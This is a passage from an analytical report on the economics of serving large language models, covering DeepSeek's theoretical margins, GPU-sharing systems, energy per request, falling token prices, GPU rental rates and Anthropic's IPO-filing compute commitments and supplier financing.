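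DeepSeek ran both models on Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market, in machines of eight chips. It used disaggregated serving, with prefill on groups of 32 chips and decode on groups of 144. The models route each token to 8 of 256 experts, so they need a very large batch to run cheaply. With the experts spread over 144 chips, each chip holds only two of them per layer, plus one expert that all tokens share.

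At the published speeds, a decode machine wrote about 14,800 tokens per second in total, and each user received 20 to 22. This implies a batch of about 700 conversations per machine, or 12,700 per group of 144 chips. By Pope's rule of thumb, Amazon's Ergo, which has a similar design, needs about 6,000 conversations at once, so DeepSeek had more than enough users to spread out the time spent reading the weights.

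On the revenue side, DeepSeek multiplied the day's tokens by the prices it charged for R1:

| Tokens | Number | R1 price per million | Theoretical revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input, already in the cache | 342 billion | $0.14 | $48,000 |
| Input, new | 266 billion | $0.55 | $146,000 |
| Output | 168 billion | $2.19 | $368,000 |
| Total | 776 billion | | $562,000 |

The service occupied 226.75 machines on average. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour per chip, that comes to $87,072 for the day. The theoretical profit is therefore 545% of cost. Companies usually state a margin as a share of revenue, which here is about 85%.

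DeepSeek gave three reasons why its actual revenue was much lower than the theoretical figure: V3 cost customers far less than R1, people used the website and app for free, and prices fell automatically at night. The post does not give the actual revenue, so readers cannot calculate the real margin. A revenue of 15.5% of the theoretical figure would have covered the chip rent, but the calculation leaves out all other costs, including wages and model training. *DeepSeek's 'Theoretical' Profit Margins Are Just That* (Advisor Perspectives, 2025) describes the openness as welcome but emphasises that the profit was only potential.

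The cost figures are more informative than the margin. At the published speeds, decode would have kept about 131 of the machines busy and prefill about 95. That split gives a cost of about $0.30 per million output tokens and $0.06 per million input tokens, including cached ones. Erdil's calculation for the same model, also at $2 an hour per chip, gave $1.10 per million output tokens at 116 tokens per second. DeepSeek served its users at about a fifth of that speed, which should lower the cost.

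DeepSeek also kept its costs down by moving some of its inference machines to research and training at night. Inference used as many as 278 machines in the daytime, and leaving the spare ones idle at night would have raised the day's cost to $106,752 and cut the theoretical profit to 426%. A firm that only serves models has no training jobs to run at night. *ConServe*, by Qiao, Yu and colleagues, instead fills idle time with jobs that can wait, such as overnight document processing, and schedules them token by token so that they do not delay live users.

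DeepSeek chose which day to publish and which numbers to include, and a company with a half-empty service would have had less reason to publish. The figures are also dated. DeepSeek has since released V4, and SemiAnalysis reports that engineers at AMD made that model run more than 100 times faster on AMD's chips within 26 days of its launch. Because software work can raise speed that much in a month, one day's output per chip is a poor guide to how the next model or another maker's hardware will perform.

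### Many models on the same chips

A service with one or two popular models can keep its chips busy. This is harder for a cloud company that offers hundreds of models, because it usually reserves at least one chip for each. *Aegaeon* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that Alibaba Cloud's Model Studio offered 779 models on about 30,000 GPUs. The least popular 94% of the models received 1.35% of the requests but took up 17.7% of the GPUs, or about 5,300 chips.

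Several models can share a chip if each is loaded when a request for it arrives, but Xiang and colleagues calculated that the savings are limited. If requests for a model arrive at random at a rate of λ per second and each takes T seconds to answer, then on average a share 1 − e^(−λT) of the models is busy at any moment. In Alibaba's data, a typical unpopular model received one request every 27 seconds and took about 17 seconds to answer it, so about 47 out of 100 such models are busy at once. A system that finishes each answer before changing models therefore needs about 47 chips for them, or one chip for about every two models.

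Aegaeon switches models in the middle of an answer. It generates some tokens for one user, moves that user's KV cache out of the chip's memory, then loads another model and generates some tokens for someone else. Users do not notice the pause because the first model generates tokens faster than they need, which builds up a small buffer. This only works if the switch is quick, so Xiang and colleagues cut the delay by up to 97%, to under a second, mainly by keeping the serving engine running between models and holding the weights ready in the host computer's memory.

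In tests on 16 H800s, Aegaeon served 70 models with ten chips for decode and six for prefill. That is seven models per decode chip, or about four per chip across the whole system. Its advantage shrank as the response-time targets got stricter. With targets of 2 seconds for the first token and 20 milliseconds for each later one, it did no better than MuxServe, an older system that keeps two models permanently on each chip.

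Alibaba then used Aegaeon for 47 models in Model Studio. The number of GPUs fell by 82%, from 1,192 to 213, and average GPU utilisation rose to 48%, from between 13% and 34%. These utilisation figures may not equal the share of possible output, because GPU tools usually report the share of time in which any kernel is running. Patil warns that this figure can be high even when the chip serves a single user.

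The 82% saving also depends on how many spare copies of the models Alibaba ran before. Of the 47 models, 28 fit on one GPU each and 19 need four, so one copy of every model would take only 104 GPUs. The old and new totals are both higher because they include spare copies, which Xiang and colleagues say Alibaba keeps for peaks in demand and failures. The old total included a great many, and an operator that had kept fewer would save less. If Alibaba could repeat the saving on all its rarely used models, it would free about 15% of its GPUs.

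The paper describes this as a beta deployment and gives no monetary costs. Alibaba Cloud (2025) says the core technology is now in use in Model Studio, where calls to models grew fifteen-fold in a year. That growth may have made some of the rarely used models busy.

Aegaeon also adds to the cost of changing chips. Its scheduler and engine are written in Python and CUDA, and they rely on CUDA's own signals to tell when a KV cache has finished moving. An operator who switched to another maker's chips would have to rebuild the part that depends on CUDA, or lose Aegaeon's saving until someone did.

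### Energy per token and energy per request

Operators often describe efficiency in joules per token. Vellaisamy, Lam and colleagues (2026) show in *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* that this number can fall while each request uses more energy. They read the built-in energy counters of an H100 and an H200, a Hopper chip with more and faster memory, while each served small open models. In one test, Llama 3.2 1B answered 16 requests at once on the H200, each with a prompt of about 4,000 tokens. When the answers grew from 10 tokens to 512, the energy per token fell from 7.46 joules to 0.72, but the energy for the whole batch rose from 1,190 joules to 5,930.

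A simple formula explains both changes:

energy for the batch = fixed energy + number of decode steps × energy per step

The fixed part is mostly the prefill, which uses the same energy however long the answer is. The two measurements imply about 1,100 joules of fixed energy and 9.4 joules per step. With 10-token answers, the batch produces 160 tokens, so the fixed energy is about 7 joules per token. With 512-token answers, it produces 8,192 tokens, and the fixed energy is only 0.13 joules per token, but each request uses about 370 joules instead of 74. An operator whose models start to write longer answers can therefore report falling energy per token while the electricity bill rises.

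The formula holds only for answers of moderate length. As a conversation gets longer, the KV cache grows and each step uses more energy. For Llama 3.1 8B in batches of 16, the energy per token rose from 0.55 joules with 128-token answers to 2.36 joules with 8,192-token answers. Long prompts also reduce the benefit of batching. With 10-token answers from the 1B model, a single request used 6.3 times as much energy per token as a batch of 16 when prompts had 512 tokens, but only 1.2 times as much when they had 4,096.

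Longer answers may be worth the energy if they are better. Vellaisamy and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B 500 mathematics problems and limited how many tokens it could use for reasoning. On the H100, with a limit of 64 tokens, the model used 317 joules per problem and answered 26% correctly. With a limit of 1,024, it used 2,351 joules per problem and answered 69% correctly, which is about a third as many correct answers per joule.

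Low utilisation wastes energy as well as rent, because a chip that holds a model in memory draws power even when idle. In the runs where Vellaisamy and colleagues estimated this idle draw, it accounted for about half of the energy in the median case, and for 79% when the chip served one user with a short prompt and a short answer. Electricity costs far less than rent, however. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, an H100 drawing its maximum of 700 watts uses about 7 cents of electricity an hour, against $2.49 in rent.

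Which chip uses less energy depends on the model. For the dense Llama models, the H200 used 16% to 39% less energy per token than the H100. For OLMoE, a small mixture of experts, the H200 used 22% more when the batch was large and the prompts short. Both chips belong to Nvidia's Hopper generation, so a comparison between makers would probably vary at least as much. The tests excluded host computer and cooling energy. They covered only models that use 8 billion weights or fewer per token, mostly run on standard PyTorch code without a serving engine, so the joule figures do not apply to a large commercial service.

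*Token-as-a-Utility* (Aun, Liew and colleagues, 2026) proves that no meter that bills customers for the resources their requests use can have all three of these properties: the charges for separate requests add up to the charge for all of them, a customer's charge does not depend on who else is using the chip, and the charges match the true cost exactly.

The proof compares serving the same requests together with serving them one at a time. In the earlier example of a 70 GB model with 64 users, the chips read 236 GB per decode step for the whole batch. Serving each user separately takes 72.6 GB per step, or about 4,650 GB for all 64. That is about 20 times as much data, but a meter with the first two properties must charge the same in both cases.

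Aun and colleagues propose a standard unit of work for every request, plus a separate rate that depends on how full the batch was. On three of Nvidia's RTX 5000 Ada workstation GPUs, this kept the energy on a customer's bill within 9% of the measured amount, while a single fixed rate gave errors of up to 70.5%. In a simulation of a service with many customers, based on those measurements, a flat charge per token mispriced customers by a factor of 7.36. The standard unit reduced this to 2.39, and a later correction for the actual batch sizes reduced it to 1.06.

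## Market data: what customers pay for tokens and chip time

Most customers see a price list rather than a meter of energy or chip time. The list covers models sold through an API, an interface that lets other software send requests to the model. In November 2026, OpenAI charged $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for GPT-6.1 Sol, according to the price table in *AgentDoG2* (2026), a paper on safety monitors for AI agents. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, cost $1.40 and $4.40. Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, cost $0.03 and $0.15. GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.5-4B are open-weight, so anyone may download the weights and sell tokens generated with them.

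### How fast prices have fallen

*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) compiles 62 prices that seven developers charged for notable models between 2020 and March 2026. Du sorted the models into tiers by input price and fitted a steady rate of decline to each tier, which gives each tier a half-life, the time its fitted price takes to halve.

| Tier | Input price per million tokens | Prices in the fit | Half-life | Price variation the fit explains |
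|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | under $0.50 | 23 | 1.10 years | 19% |
| Mid | $0.50 to $5 | 25 | 1.55 years | 31% |
| Flagship | over $5 | 12 | 3.59 years | 3% |

Du's headline figure is a 600-fold price drop, from $60 for GPT-3 in June 2020 to $0.10 for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash in February 2025. That implies the price halved about every six months, much faster than in any tier, because the figure compares an expensive early model with one of the cheapest later ones.

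The tier results are weak evidence. The fits explain little of the variation, and almost none for flagships. Sorting models by price also distorts the trend, because a model whose price drops far enough leaves its tier, and its decline is then left out of that tier's trend. Du also applies the tiers inconsistently, using GPT-4, at $30, both as an example of a flagship and as the start of the mid-tier decline.

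*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) covers 21,024 list prices for 3,208 models, mostly collected from archived web pages. Individual models' prices fell by only 7% a year from January 2025 to July 2026, because providers rarely change the price of a model already on sale. OpenAI's o1 still cost $60 per million output tokens in September 2026, when its successor o3 cost $8, according to *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026).

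To hold quality constant, Zhu estimated a capability score for each model from 64 benchmarks and fitted this equation:

log of price = a + b × capability + month effect

The month effects track the price of a fixed level of capability, which fell by about 40% a year (95% interval: 10% to 59%). The average list price rose slightly over the period, so the whole decline came from better models arriving at about the same price as the ones they surpassed. Half of the decline occurred in just two months, February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data. The month effects did not fall from January to July 2026.

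Prices in Du's economy and mid tiers fell by 47% and 36% a year, on either side of Zhu's figure. The agreement is partly coincidental, because Du does not adjust for quality. Zhu's figure ranges from 29% to 59%, depending on how the calculation treats errors in the capability scores and which benchmarks link old models to new ones.

Epoch AI found a much faster decline. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman 2026) tracks the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games. That cost has fallen by 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye 2026) gives the example of GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science. In January 2025 a model in OpenAI's o3 series scored 75% at about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched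 that score at $0.0004 a question, a figure that *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok 2026) quotes from the same research. At Zhu's rate of 40% a year, the cost would have fallen only to about 14 cents.

Roodman's method counts the cost of a whole answer, so it captures savings from shorter answers as well as cheaper tokens. It also picks the cheapest model at each date, while Zhu averages all models on sale. Some of the decline may come from leaked benchmark questions, since a small, cheap model that has seen them in training can score well. Zhu found patterns consistent with such leaks in six of nine benchmarks. Zhu also tried to measure the price of a completed task but could not tell whether it rose or fell. That analysis had only one token count per model and covered 14 of the 87 models on Epoch's list of cheapest options.

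### Input, cached input and output

Customers pay five times as much for output tokens as for input tokens with GPT-6.1 Sol, and about three times as much with GLM-5.3. Serving costs differ by a similar factor. On the day for which DeepSeek published data, an output token cost about five times as much to serve as an input token, because decode spreads each read of the weights over far fewer tokens than prefill does.

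Cached input, which needs no new prefill, usually sells for 5% to 10% of the normal input price. Aun and colleagues calculate that this price is too low to cover the cost of rereading the cached tokens during decode. On Llama 3.1 8B, with a 420-token answer, a cached token costs 64% as much to serve as a fresh one. The same formula gives about 17% for a 50-token answer and 89% for a 2,000-token one. Providers recover the difference through the output price, so if all customers pay the same rate, those with short prompts help pay for those with long ones.

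Coding agents, which work through software tasks in many steps, depend heavily on this discount because they resend the conversation at each step. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) found that in tests at the list prices of the model Kimi K3, with the model using little reasoning, cached input was about 90% of the tokens and 27% of the bill. Output was under 4% of the tokens but 54% of the bill. These shares imply that a cached token cost a tenth as much as a fresh one, and an output token five times as much as a fresh one.

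### Fast, standard and overnight service

Fast service costs more to provide, mainly because it requires smaller batches, and several firms now charge for it separately. Amazon Bedrock has a "Priority Tier", Google and Microsoft sell reserved throughput, and Anthropic offers a fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6.

The price of a fast mode may include more than the extra cost of serving it. The fast modes that Pope described gave 2.5 times the speed for six times the price. In the worked example of a 70 GB model, cutting the batch from 64 users to 8 gives 2.6 times the speed at three times the cost per token. The example leaves out network delay, which would explain part of the gap. The rest could be a premium that impatient customers are willing to pay.

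McDougall and Sankaralingam (2026), in *Pricing Time, Not Just Tokens*, work out how a seller should set such a premium. They give each customer's task this value:

value = x^α × y^β × (longest tolerable delay − actual delay)^γ

Here x and y are the input and output tokens, α and β describe how much additional tokens help, and γ measures the customer's impatience, which the seller cannot observe. McDougall and Sankaralingam prove that a seller with fast and slow hardware can set prices so that impatient customers choose the fast tier and patient customers choose the slow one, as long as the impatient customers gain more from upgrading. They tested the result with speed data for eight-chip machines using Nvidia's H100 and the newer B200, and it held in 83% of 105 configurations.

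In a pricing model with a single seller, offering two tiers earned 26% to 66% more profit than the best single tier when chip costs were a large share of what a request was worth. When answers were worth far more than the chip time, the faster hardware suited all customers, so one tier was enough. The gain would probably be smaller where customers can buy the same open-weight model from other sellers. The pricing model also predicts no volume discounts, which fits flat price lists but not the discounts that large customers negotiate.

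Overnight service is cheap because customers who can wait let the provider run large batches and use idle chips. *ModelLess* (2026) describes a system whose lowest tier runs only on completely idle chips and gives them back as soon as live traffic arrives. If the provider has already paid for those chips, the extra cost is little more than electricity. Once the idle chips run out, a provider that buys more for overnight work must recover their full cost.

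### Why a cheaper token can mean a bigger bill

The bill for a task is the price per token multiplied by the number of tokens, and the number of tokens has grown. Many recent models write out intermediate reasoning steps before they answer, and the provider may hide these steps but still bills them as output. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* reports that turning on reasoning in one 4-billion-weight Qwen model raised token use from 1,943 to 8,728 per question and accuracy from 53% to 77%. Even if the price per token had fallen by 40%, each question would have cost 2.7 times as much with reasoning as it did without.

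*The Reasoning Tax* (Wani, Dholakia and Ellison, 2026), from the computer maker Lenovo, is the broadest measurement. It analyses 151 runs on seven benchmarks, using prices from late May 2026. In the median run with reasoning, reasoning tokens made up 94.7% of the cost.

To judge whether the extra tokens were worth it, they divided the gain in accuracy, in percentage points, by the factor by which generated tokens increased. Gaining five points for five times the tokens scores 1. They treat 1 as breaking even, but acknowledge that this threshold is a convention. Competition mathematics scored well above 1 on average. MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, scored low because more reasoning cannot supply a fact the model never learned.

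Providers also let customers choose how much a model reasons, but the highest settings often added little. The token figures below are derived from the scores that Wani and colleagues published.

| Model and benchmark | Change in effort | Generated tokens | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, competition mathematics | medium to extra high | 2.3 times as many | +2.3 points |
| GPT-5.2, broad knowledge | medium to extra high | 5.9 times as many | +1.5 points |
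| GPT-5.2, programming | medium to extra high | 3.3 times as many | −0.5 points |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, PhD-level science | high to maximum | 2.7 times as many | −1.7 points |

GLM-5.3's output costs more per solved task at maximum effort than at high effort. *Exstill* (2026) reports that on Z.ai's coding benchmark, the model solved 31.4% of tasks at high effort, using about 50,000 output tokens per task, and 34.5% at maximum effort, using about 75,000. At $4.40 per million output tokens, the output for each attempt costs $0.22 at high effort and $0.33 at maximum, or about $0.70 and $0.96 per solved task.

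A low list price is a poor guide when choosing between models. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, ran eight reasoning models on nine tasks and found that in 21.8% of the comparisons the model with the lower list price cost more in total, by a factor of up to 28. The effort setting also changes the cost of using a single model. *The Price of Thinking* (2026) found that a call cost one cent more when the request explicitly asked for high effort than when it left the setting out. It detected no difference in accuracy, though its data could not rule out a gain of up to 4.7 points.

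These findings are compatible with Epoch AI's 13-fold annual fall, which assumes a customer who wants the same score each year and always switches to the cheapest way of getting it. Customers who move to each new leading model pay more. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of running the leading models on benchmarks rose 3-fold to 18-fold a year, while the price of a fixed level of performance fell.

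### What chip time costs

Published rents for the same chip vary widely. GPUTable's *Live Cloud GPU Prices* tracks the cheapest offer across more than 35 providers, including spot offers, which a provider can usually withdraw at short notice. *Which GPU for Clef, JEV, and Kolibri* (Mills, 2026) gives the October list prices of one rental firm, Massed Compute. *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports implied market rents for the newest Nvidia chips in late November.

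| Chip | Cheapest offer, September 2026 | Massed Compute, October | Implied rent, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | $0.13 | $1.35 | |
| Nvidia H100 | $0.16 | $2.73 | |
| Nvidia H200 | $1.00 | $3.62 | |
| Nvidia B200 | $3.06 | | $9.52 |
| Nvidia B300 | $3.51 | | $10.85 |
| AMD MI300X | $1.11 | | |
| AMD MI325X | $2.88 | | |
| AMD MI355X | $4.50 | | |

All figures are dollars per chip per hour. The columns measure different things, so the jump in the B200 row does not show that rents tripled in the autumn. Rates also depend on contract length. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia's B200 Rental Data Covers Spot and Fixed-Term Contracts* (2026), the B200 has separate rates for spot use and for one-year and two-year contracts.

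Two averages of the rental price for the same chip can differ in the same week. *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that in mid-October an index of actual H100 transactions stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median of 36 advertised rates was $3.53. This 29% gap is as large as many of the differences between chips that a buyer might hope to exploit. In the worked example, using the advertised rate instead of the transaction rate raises the cost at 64 users from $0.84 to $1.09 per million tokens.

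Rents for older chips appear to have risen during 2026. *The Embedder's Dilemma* gave a price of $2.49 for an H100 in March, about 10% below the October transaction price, although the two figures come from different sources. Massed Compute raised its price for the L40S, a cheaper Nvidia chip, from $0.88 to $0.97 in September. H100 and H200 rents were still rising in late November. A chip from 2022 would normally lose value as faster ones arrive, so the increase suggests demand exceeded supply.

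Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium have no comparable open market, so a buyer comparing them with Nvidia's chips has to rely on one seller's list price or a private quote.

### From price to cost

If competition pushed every price down to cost, a price list would show what serving costs. Wani and colleagues tested how far apart the two are. They ran open models on their own machine with eight Nvidia B300s and divided its full cost over five years, about $1 million, by the tokens it produced. Cloud prices were 2 to 26 times as high:

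| Model | Cloud price per million tokens | Calculated cost on own machine |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | $3.60 | $0.142 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | $3.60 | $0.181 |
| Qwen3-32B | $0.52 | $0.196 |
| Gemma 4 31B | $0.37 | $0.192 |

Lenovo sells such machines. The calculation assumes that the machine is always busy and puts the cost of a B300 at just under $3 an hour. At November's implied rent of $10.85 an hour, Qwen3.5-397B would cost about $0.54 per million tokens on a machine that is always busy and about $1.80 at 30% utilisation. The second figure is half the cloud price, so the gap narrows from 26 times to about two.

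The same adjustment puts the cost of Gemma 4 31B at about $0.73 even on a busy machine, twice its cloud price of $0.37. The comparison is rough because the cloud price dates from May and the rent from November. Still, a provider selling at that price must either have cheaper chips than the market now offers, from an earlier purchase or a long contract, or be selling at a loss.

Differences in price do not follow differences in cost. Qwen3.6-27B and Qwen3-32B cost nearly the same to run on Lenovo's machine, yet Qwen3.6-27B sold for seven times as much. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) likewise found that the prices of open-weight models do not follow how many weights they have in total or how many they use per token. Many providers set their prices close to the developer's official price, so several sellers of one model may all be copying the same reference price.

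Scarcity also weakens the link between price and cost. A 10% rise in rent raises the cost of every token by 10%, but providers rarely pass such changes on, so their margins absorb them in the short run. Of 203 models that Zhu could price in both July and August 2026, 72% kept exactly the same price.

Du nevertheless infers cost directly from price in two places. First, Du credits software and model design with the whole fall in cost and cheaper chips with none. Du has no data on what providers spend, so this calculation counts any cut in profit margins as better technology. Second, Du argues that o1's high price reflected market power. DeepSeek-R1 entered the market at $0.55 per million input tokens when o1 cost $15, and Du reasons that no firm could profitably sell reasoning at $0.55 if it were inherently expensive. DeepSeek's own figures support the claim that R1 could be sold profitably,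 since its price was several times the chip rent. But o1 is a different model, and OpenAI has not published its size or what it costs to serve.

Competition from open-weight models limits prices, as the jump in Zhu's index when R1 arrived shows. The most informative price is therefore the lowest one that several independent providers sustain for the same open-weight model. That price is probably at or above the most efficient provider's cost. The service may still differ between providers. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (2026) timed 28,151 calls to open-weight models and found large differences in delay between providers. Price lists also seldom name the chips a provider uses, so a lower price does not prove that its chips are cheaper to run.

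## Company accounts and contracts: what AI firms spend on chips

Price lists do not show what providers pay for their chips, and most AI developers are private companies that do not publish accounts. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its accounts in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus, or S-1, that a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before it first sells shares to the public. Anthropic filed the S-1 on October 26 and amended it on November 2 to add unaudited third-quarter results. Anthropic's largest operating expense is compute, the chip capacity that it rents or leases.

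### Compute expense by quarter

Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026 and took in $16.286 billion of revenue, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). *Anthropic, Amended* (2026), from the newsletter Cape Fear Advisors, puts the third-quarter expense at $9.863 billion, up 77.4% on the second quarter. Together, these figures imply expenses of about $3.39 billion in the first quarter and $5.56 billion in the second.

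| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Share of revenue | Revenue per dollar of compute | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | $4.73bn | $3.39bn | 72% | $1.40 | −$1.67bn |
| April to June | $11.56bn | $5.56bn | 48% | $2.08 | +$0.97bn |
| July to September | $16.96bn | $9.86bn | 58% | $1.72 | −$0.57bn |

Anthropic's compute cost about twice its revenue in the first half of 2025 and 55% of it in the first half of 2026, according to Zinner (2026) in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*. Anthropic attributes the drop to revenue growing faster than the cost of capacity it had committed to in advance. Patil's tests on a rented server showed the same effect on a small scale, with each extra request lowering the average cost because the rent was fixed.

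In the third quarter Anthropic needed more capacity than it had secured, so it bought $5.0 billion of compute, about half the total, under short-term commitments. According to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), the company says this compute cost "significantly more than comparable compute" under its multi-year contracts. The company does not give the premium, but the table allows a rough estimate. If short-term capacity cost 50% more, the same chips on long-term contracts would have cost $3.3 billion, and Anthropic would have earned about $2.07 per dollar of compute, almost the same as in the spring.

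Price cuts and contractual discounts also contributed to the fall. They took about $600 million off revenue between the two quarters, according to Nolan (2026), *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Without them the ratio would have been $1.78, so a premium of about 40% would be enough to explain the rest of the fall. That premium is uncertain, because chips used for research bring in no revenue at first, and the second quarter probably included some short-term capacity too.

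The operating loss also included $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees' donations. Without those charges and share-based pay, Anthropic made a profit, although its adjusted margin fell from 19% to 15%. Anthropic says it will replace the short-term capacity as cheaper long-term capacity arrives. Dina (2026) reports in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* that TechCrunch thought the fall in margin was more likely to be temporary than lasting.

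Anthropic's cost of revenue for the tokens it served was $2.4 billion in the first half of the year, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). If all of that was compute, serving customers took 27% of the half-year's compute bill. Downing (2026) also puts the share at less than a third in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.

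On these numbers, serving cost Anthropic about 15 cents per dollar of revenue, a margin of 85%. DeepSeek's theoretical margin was about the same, but Anthropic's figure uses revenue it received. The split between serving and research is an estimate. When the same chips can do both, a company has to decide which activity to charge for idle hours and for spare capacity kept for busy periods. Serving looks cheaper if the company charges these to research, or if it books the tokens it gives to free users as a marketing cost.

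### Commitments by supplier and chip

Anthropic's largest contracts run for years, and its main suppliers offer different accelerators. The amounts below come from Zinner, except the Google figure, which is the higher one from the November amendment.

| Supplier | Accelerators on offer | Commitment | Runs until | How Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | TPU, Nvidia | at least $121.3bn | July 2033 | if Google seriously breaches the contract and does not fix it |
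| Amazon | Trainium, Nvidia | at least $110.0bn | April 2036 | if Amazon does the same |
| Microsoft | Nvidia, AMD, Maia | at least $44.9bn | May 2033 | if Microsoft does the same, or for capacity it never delivers |
| SpaceXAI | Nvidia | up to $120.5bn | 2029 | on 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |
| Google and others | TPU | about $125–150bn, for delivery in 2028–31 | not stated | payments depend on delivery and deployment |

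Anthropic's minimum commitments to three cloud providers total $276.2 billion, which it owes whether or not it uses the capacity (Sean 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*). Under the Google and Amazon contracts, it must pay the difference if it spends less than the minimum. The minimums are in dollars, so it is unclear from them how much of the Amazon money will go to Trainium time and how much to Nvidia time.

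Anthropic's spending under its contract with SpaceXAI, a subsidiary of Elon Musk's SpaceX, reaches about $3.1 billion a month once all the chips are in place, which Anthropic expects in December 2026. Either company can cancel after the initial periods end in January and March 2027, so Anthropic may spend less than the maximum of $120.5 billion.

Anthropic is also setting up dedicated data centres under a programme called Anthropic Direct. Partners provide the buildings and power, and Anthropic leases the chips. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) puts the rent at $125.2 billion over five years, before interest.

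### Why the press totals differ

The October filing left the table of total commitments blank, so journalists calculated the early totals themselves, adding these contracts up in different ways. *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion in Signed AI* (2026), from the investment site AIStockWire, later gave another total.

| Total | Given by | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $475bn | Kahn | cloud contracts with Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceXAI, Nscale and Lambda |
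| $542–567bn | Forlini | $417bn of deals that start in 2026 and 2027, plus the $125–150bn of later TPU capacity |
| up to $750bn | Kahn | the $475bn plus deals to lease chips |
| $800bn | Downing | TPU and GPU contracts together |
| $671.5bn | AIStockWire | signed contracts at face value, including ceilings |
| $895.4bn | Rijo, from the November amendment | all purchase commitments and leases, nearly all of them for compute and infrastructure |

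Kahn's higher total matches the sum of the $475 billion, the $125.2 billion of leases and the top of the TPU estimate, so it probably counts all three. Downing's total is higher still, so it probably includes both the SpaceXAI ceiling and the TPU estimate.

Anthropic's own figure of $895.4 billion is the best one to use for what it has signed. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports that this total excludes a further $150–175 billion in estimated compute payments, which looks like an updated version of the TPU estimate.

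The total also includes money that Anthropic may never pay. According to Cape Fear Advisors, about $213.8 billion either depends on conditions, such as the supplier raising money or finding a building, or is in contracts that one side can end. $34.9 billion of the commitment to Lambda, a cloud company that rents out AI chips, lapses if Lambda does not secure the lease on its facility. AIStockWire classifies $441.7 billion of Anthropic's contracts as non-cancellable.

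Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem* that about $448 billion of the commitments falls due before the end of 2030. Spread evenly from October 2026, that is about $105 billion a year. To keep earning $1.72 in revenue per dollar spent, as it did in the third quarter, Anthropic would need about $181 billion a year, against roughly $68 billion at the third quarter's pace. If demand falls short, Anthropic pays for idle chips, and customers have promised much less than it would need. The contracted revenue still to come was about $10.8 billion in June. Around 80% of first-half revenue came from businesses that pay by use, and Kahn notes that many of them can cut back or leave with little or no notice.

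### Suppliers that lend to their customer

Some of the companies that sell Anthropic compute also finance it. The largest such arrangement is with Broadcom, a chip company that also helps Google design and produce TPUs. An Anthropic subsidiary leases equipment from Broadcom for a quarterly fee. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that Anthropic can pay this fee with up to $42 billion in notes, or promises to pay later. The notes can cover only this fee, and Broadcom provides no cash.

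The notes carry 9% interest a year, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during what the contract calls a Breach Period. Broadcom adds the interest to the debt each quarter instead of collecting it in cash. After three years, a dollar of rent paid with a note becomes a debt of $1.31 at 9% or $1.47 at 13%.

Interest at this rate raises the hourly cost of a chip. A $500,000 server used for five years costs $11.42 an hour before interest. If the owner borrows the full price at 9% and repays it in five equal annual instalments, the server costs $14.67 an hour, or 28% more. Cutting the server's life to four years, without interest, would raise the hourly cost almost as much.

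A separate $63 billion deal puts more of the risk on Broadcom. Three banks and the investment firm Blackstone are financing a new company that will buy chips from Broadcom and rent them to Anthropic from 2027. Dina reports that Broadcom will absorb the losses if Anthropic defaults.

Google has offered Anthropic up to $20 billion of further financing, subject to revenue targets and to conditions in certain compute contracts. Amazon has offered up to $15 billion, available in $5 billion steps as Anthropic meets milestones for compute capacity. These terms add to the cost of switching chips. Broadcom's notes can be used only for Broadcom's equipment, and Amazon's financing could be delayed if Anthropic shifted growth away from Amazon's capacity.

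Whether such financing will last is disputed. In October Musk wrote that debt markets had almost entirely closed to companies without substantial revenue outside AI data centres. SpaceX competes with those companies for Anthropic's business, so he has an interest in the claim. But Hutcheson (2026), in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, concludes from Anthropic's build-out that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth in compute.

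### What chip sellers and other AI firms disclose

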